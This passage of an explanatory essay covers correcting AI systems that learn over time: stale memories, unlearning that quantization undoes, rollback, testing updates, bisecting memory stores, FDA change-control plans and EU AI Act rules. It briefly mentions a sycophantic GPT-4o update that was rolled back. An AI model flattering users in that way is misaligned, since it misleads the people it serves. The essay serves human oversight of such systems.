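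In a test where user preferences changed, an agent that kept everything succeeded in 13.8% of tasks after the preferences were reversed, compared with 83.7% for an agent with no memory. The best version of the new mechanism reached 87.2%. Over the whole test, however, its success rate was statistically indistinguishable from the no-memory agent's, so it prevented the harm from old preferences but showed no measurable benefit from remembering preferences.

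Zhou and colleagues also had a real language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, answer questions from a stream of facts that included updates to earlier ones. It answered 58.3% correctly when the memory kept every fact and 89.0% when each new fact replaced the old one. The more elaborate mechanism also scored 89.0%, so plain replacement is enough when someone states the new fact outright. When an answer required several connected facts, the mechanism scored only 4.0%.

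All this depends on recognising that two entries are about the same thing. Zhou and colleagues gave their program fixed labels for this, but a real memory store might contain "Parcels arrive on Tuesdays" and "The courier has a new timetable" with no label to link them. *StaleBench* (2026), which tests memory on real facts that changed, reports that weak matching lowers current memory systems' rate of up-to-date answers by tens of percentage points.

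Ranking facts by date doesn't fully solve the problem either. According to *StaleBench*, it can put the current fact first when the dates are reliable, but it fails on the facts that change most, and outdated versions still reach the model. *StaleBench* also compared two set-ups that returned the same top result for every question. When the prompt didn't show dates, the two still differed in answer accuracy by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another. A manager who checks only the top search result could therefore miss an old policy further down that misleads the agent.

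### Removing a lesson from the weights

If the shop has trained its model on the refund conversation, there is no entry to withdraw. The only certain way to remove the conversation's influence is to retrain the model without it, starting from a version saved before that training. The shop then has to repeat every later update, so it needs to have kept the data for them.

In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to do this with less computation. They divide the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. With 20 equal parts, removing one conversation means retraining only one model, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. But each model learns from less data, which usually makes it weaker. And if similar refunds occur in all 20 parts, removing the lesson means retraining every model, which saves no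 computation.

Approximate unlearning changes the existing model instead. A common approach trains it to keep its performance on some examples while getting worse at others:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

Both terms measure error. Training minimizes the total, so the minus sign pushes up the model's error on the examples to forget. If λ is large, the model may also lose useful skills that those examples involve, such as writing a polite reply about a parcel. If λ is small, the model keeps much of what it learned from them.

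In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues measured how much knowledge such methods suppress without removing it. After unlearning with methods designed to protect a model's other abilities, the models still had, on average, 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. The researchers then stored the weights with fewer digits, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run, and the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding erased many of the changes. A shop would have to test the compressed model that its customers use, since tests of the full version might miss the remaining knowledge.

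Most unlearning research also concerns facts or passages of text, but the refund lesson is a tendency, and it can appear in cases unlike any of the examples the AI was meant to forget. The manager would have to test the AI on new refund requests to find out whether the tendency was gone.

Restoring a saved version of the model is a faster remedy. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o after the sycophantic update. A shop that updates its model weekly and discovers the problem after six weeks could return to the version from before the bad update, but would lose six weeks of learning. It could then train that version on the newer conversations, leaving out the bad refunds. However, the faulty model wrote the replies in those conversations, so training on them might bring the habit back, perhaps even training on the ones about sizes and colours.

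Some developers keep each update in a separate add-on, like the LoRA add-ons in the experiments on subliminal learning. They can then remove a faulty update without changing the main model. This works best for the most recent update, because any later add-ons would have been trained with the faulty one in place.

### Testing a whole update

These remedies are expensive, so a developer has good reason to test an updated model before releasing it. A person then approves or rejects the update as a whole.

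Suppose the shop tries the updated model on 200 test requests and the model grants no improper refunds. The manager can be 95% confident that the true rate of improper refunds is below about 1.5%. With 20,000 refund requests a year, that could still mean up to 300 improper refunds. If only 1% of requests involve a signed-for parcel, there is also a 13% chance that 200 randomly drawn test cases include none. The shop should include such cases deliberately and report their results separately.

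The manager should read the cases in which the two models differ, because a single total can hide a change. Suppose the old model handles 180 of the 200 requests correctly and the new one 181. The new model may have got 12 requests right that the old one got wrong, and 11 wrong that the old one got right. If all 11 involve signed-for parcels, the manager has found the refund lesson, though the total alone would have suggested a slight improvement.

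Testing also takes time. At 30 seconds a reply, judging 200 replies takes 100 minutes. Cursor can produce a new version of its coding model about every five hours, so judging 200 replies for each version would take a person about eight hours a day. When updates are this frequent, people can realistically choose the tests and limits, look at the differences, and leave the rest to a program. The developer can also release the update to a few per cent of customers first and watch the refunds.

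Testing the whole system can reveal effects that no single item shows, such as a trait picked up from harmless number lists or a rule that follows from two true memories. But some faults can be found only by checking the items themselves. A customer's diagnosis in a shop's memory store may not affect any test result, even though the shop shouldn't have it. A test can also show that refunds have gone up without showing why.

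With a readable store, the manager can use tests to search for the cause. The shop removes half of the memories and repeats the refund test. If the improper refunds stop, the cause is in the removed half. Otherwise, it is in the remaining half. Repeating this on the suspicious half narrows 1,000 memories to a single memory after ten rounds. Each round needs enough test cases to tell a real change from chance. If two memories cause the problem together, removing either one stops it, so the search finds only one of them. If the information were stored in the model's weights instead, each round would require training a new model.

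### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators have had to decide how much a company may update a device without asking for permission again. In the United States, a company normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

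The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that each plan have three parts. In the first, the company describes the changes it intends to make. In the second, it explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results the new version must achieve. In the third, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will limit the risks. The guidance covers both automatic and manual updates.

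A hypothetical company sells software that finds possible tumours in chest X-rays. Its plan allows retraining on images from new types of scanner. Each new version must find at least 90% of the tumours in a set of images that the company never uses for training, and raise no more false alarms than the old version. The company can release an update if it passes; otherwise the old version stays in use. Extending the software to children would change what the device is for, so the company would have to apply again.

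The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness. The shop's refund agent would probably not be one of them. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and needs a new one after a substantial modification. Under *Article 43.4*, as reproduced on the compliance site myctrl.tools, changes in a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. The European Commission's page on *Recital 128* gives a new operating system and a new purpose as examples of changes that require another assessment.

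The provider does the assessment itself for most uses the Act lists as high-risk, so this approval is less independent than the FDA's. It is also unclear how precisely a provider has to describe future learning. A provider can specify the data, the tests and the limits on performance, but can't list the lessons its agent will draw from next year's conversations. The recital refers to systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions, which seems broad enough to include an agent that learns through written memories.

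These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July, delayed them, partly because technical standards were lacking. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

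Article 15 of the Act also covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will feed back in this way, and must deal with any loops that remain. According to a recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, such biases can gradually grow.

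Suppose an AI ranks job applicants and learns from the interviews that follow. If it wrongly ranks people from one college low, recruiters don't interview them, and the AI gets no evidence of its mistake. The next version may rank them lower still. A test based on past interviews would miss the mistake, because the AI's rankings determined who was interviewed.

The Act therefore also requires monitoring after release. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this helps deal sooner with risks from systems that continue to learn. In the recruitment example, the company would learn little by monitoring only the applicants it interviewed. It would also have to interview a random sample of those the AI ranked low, much as Stripe let through some payments it would otherwise have blocked.
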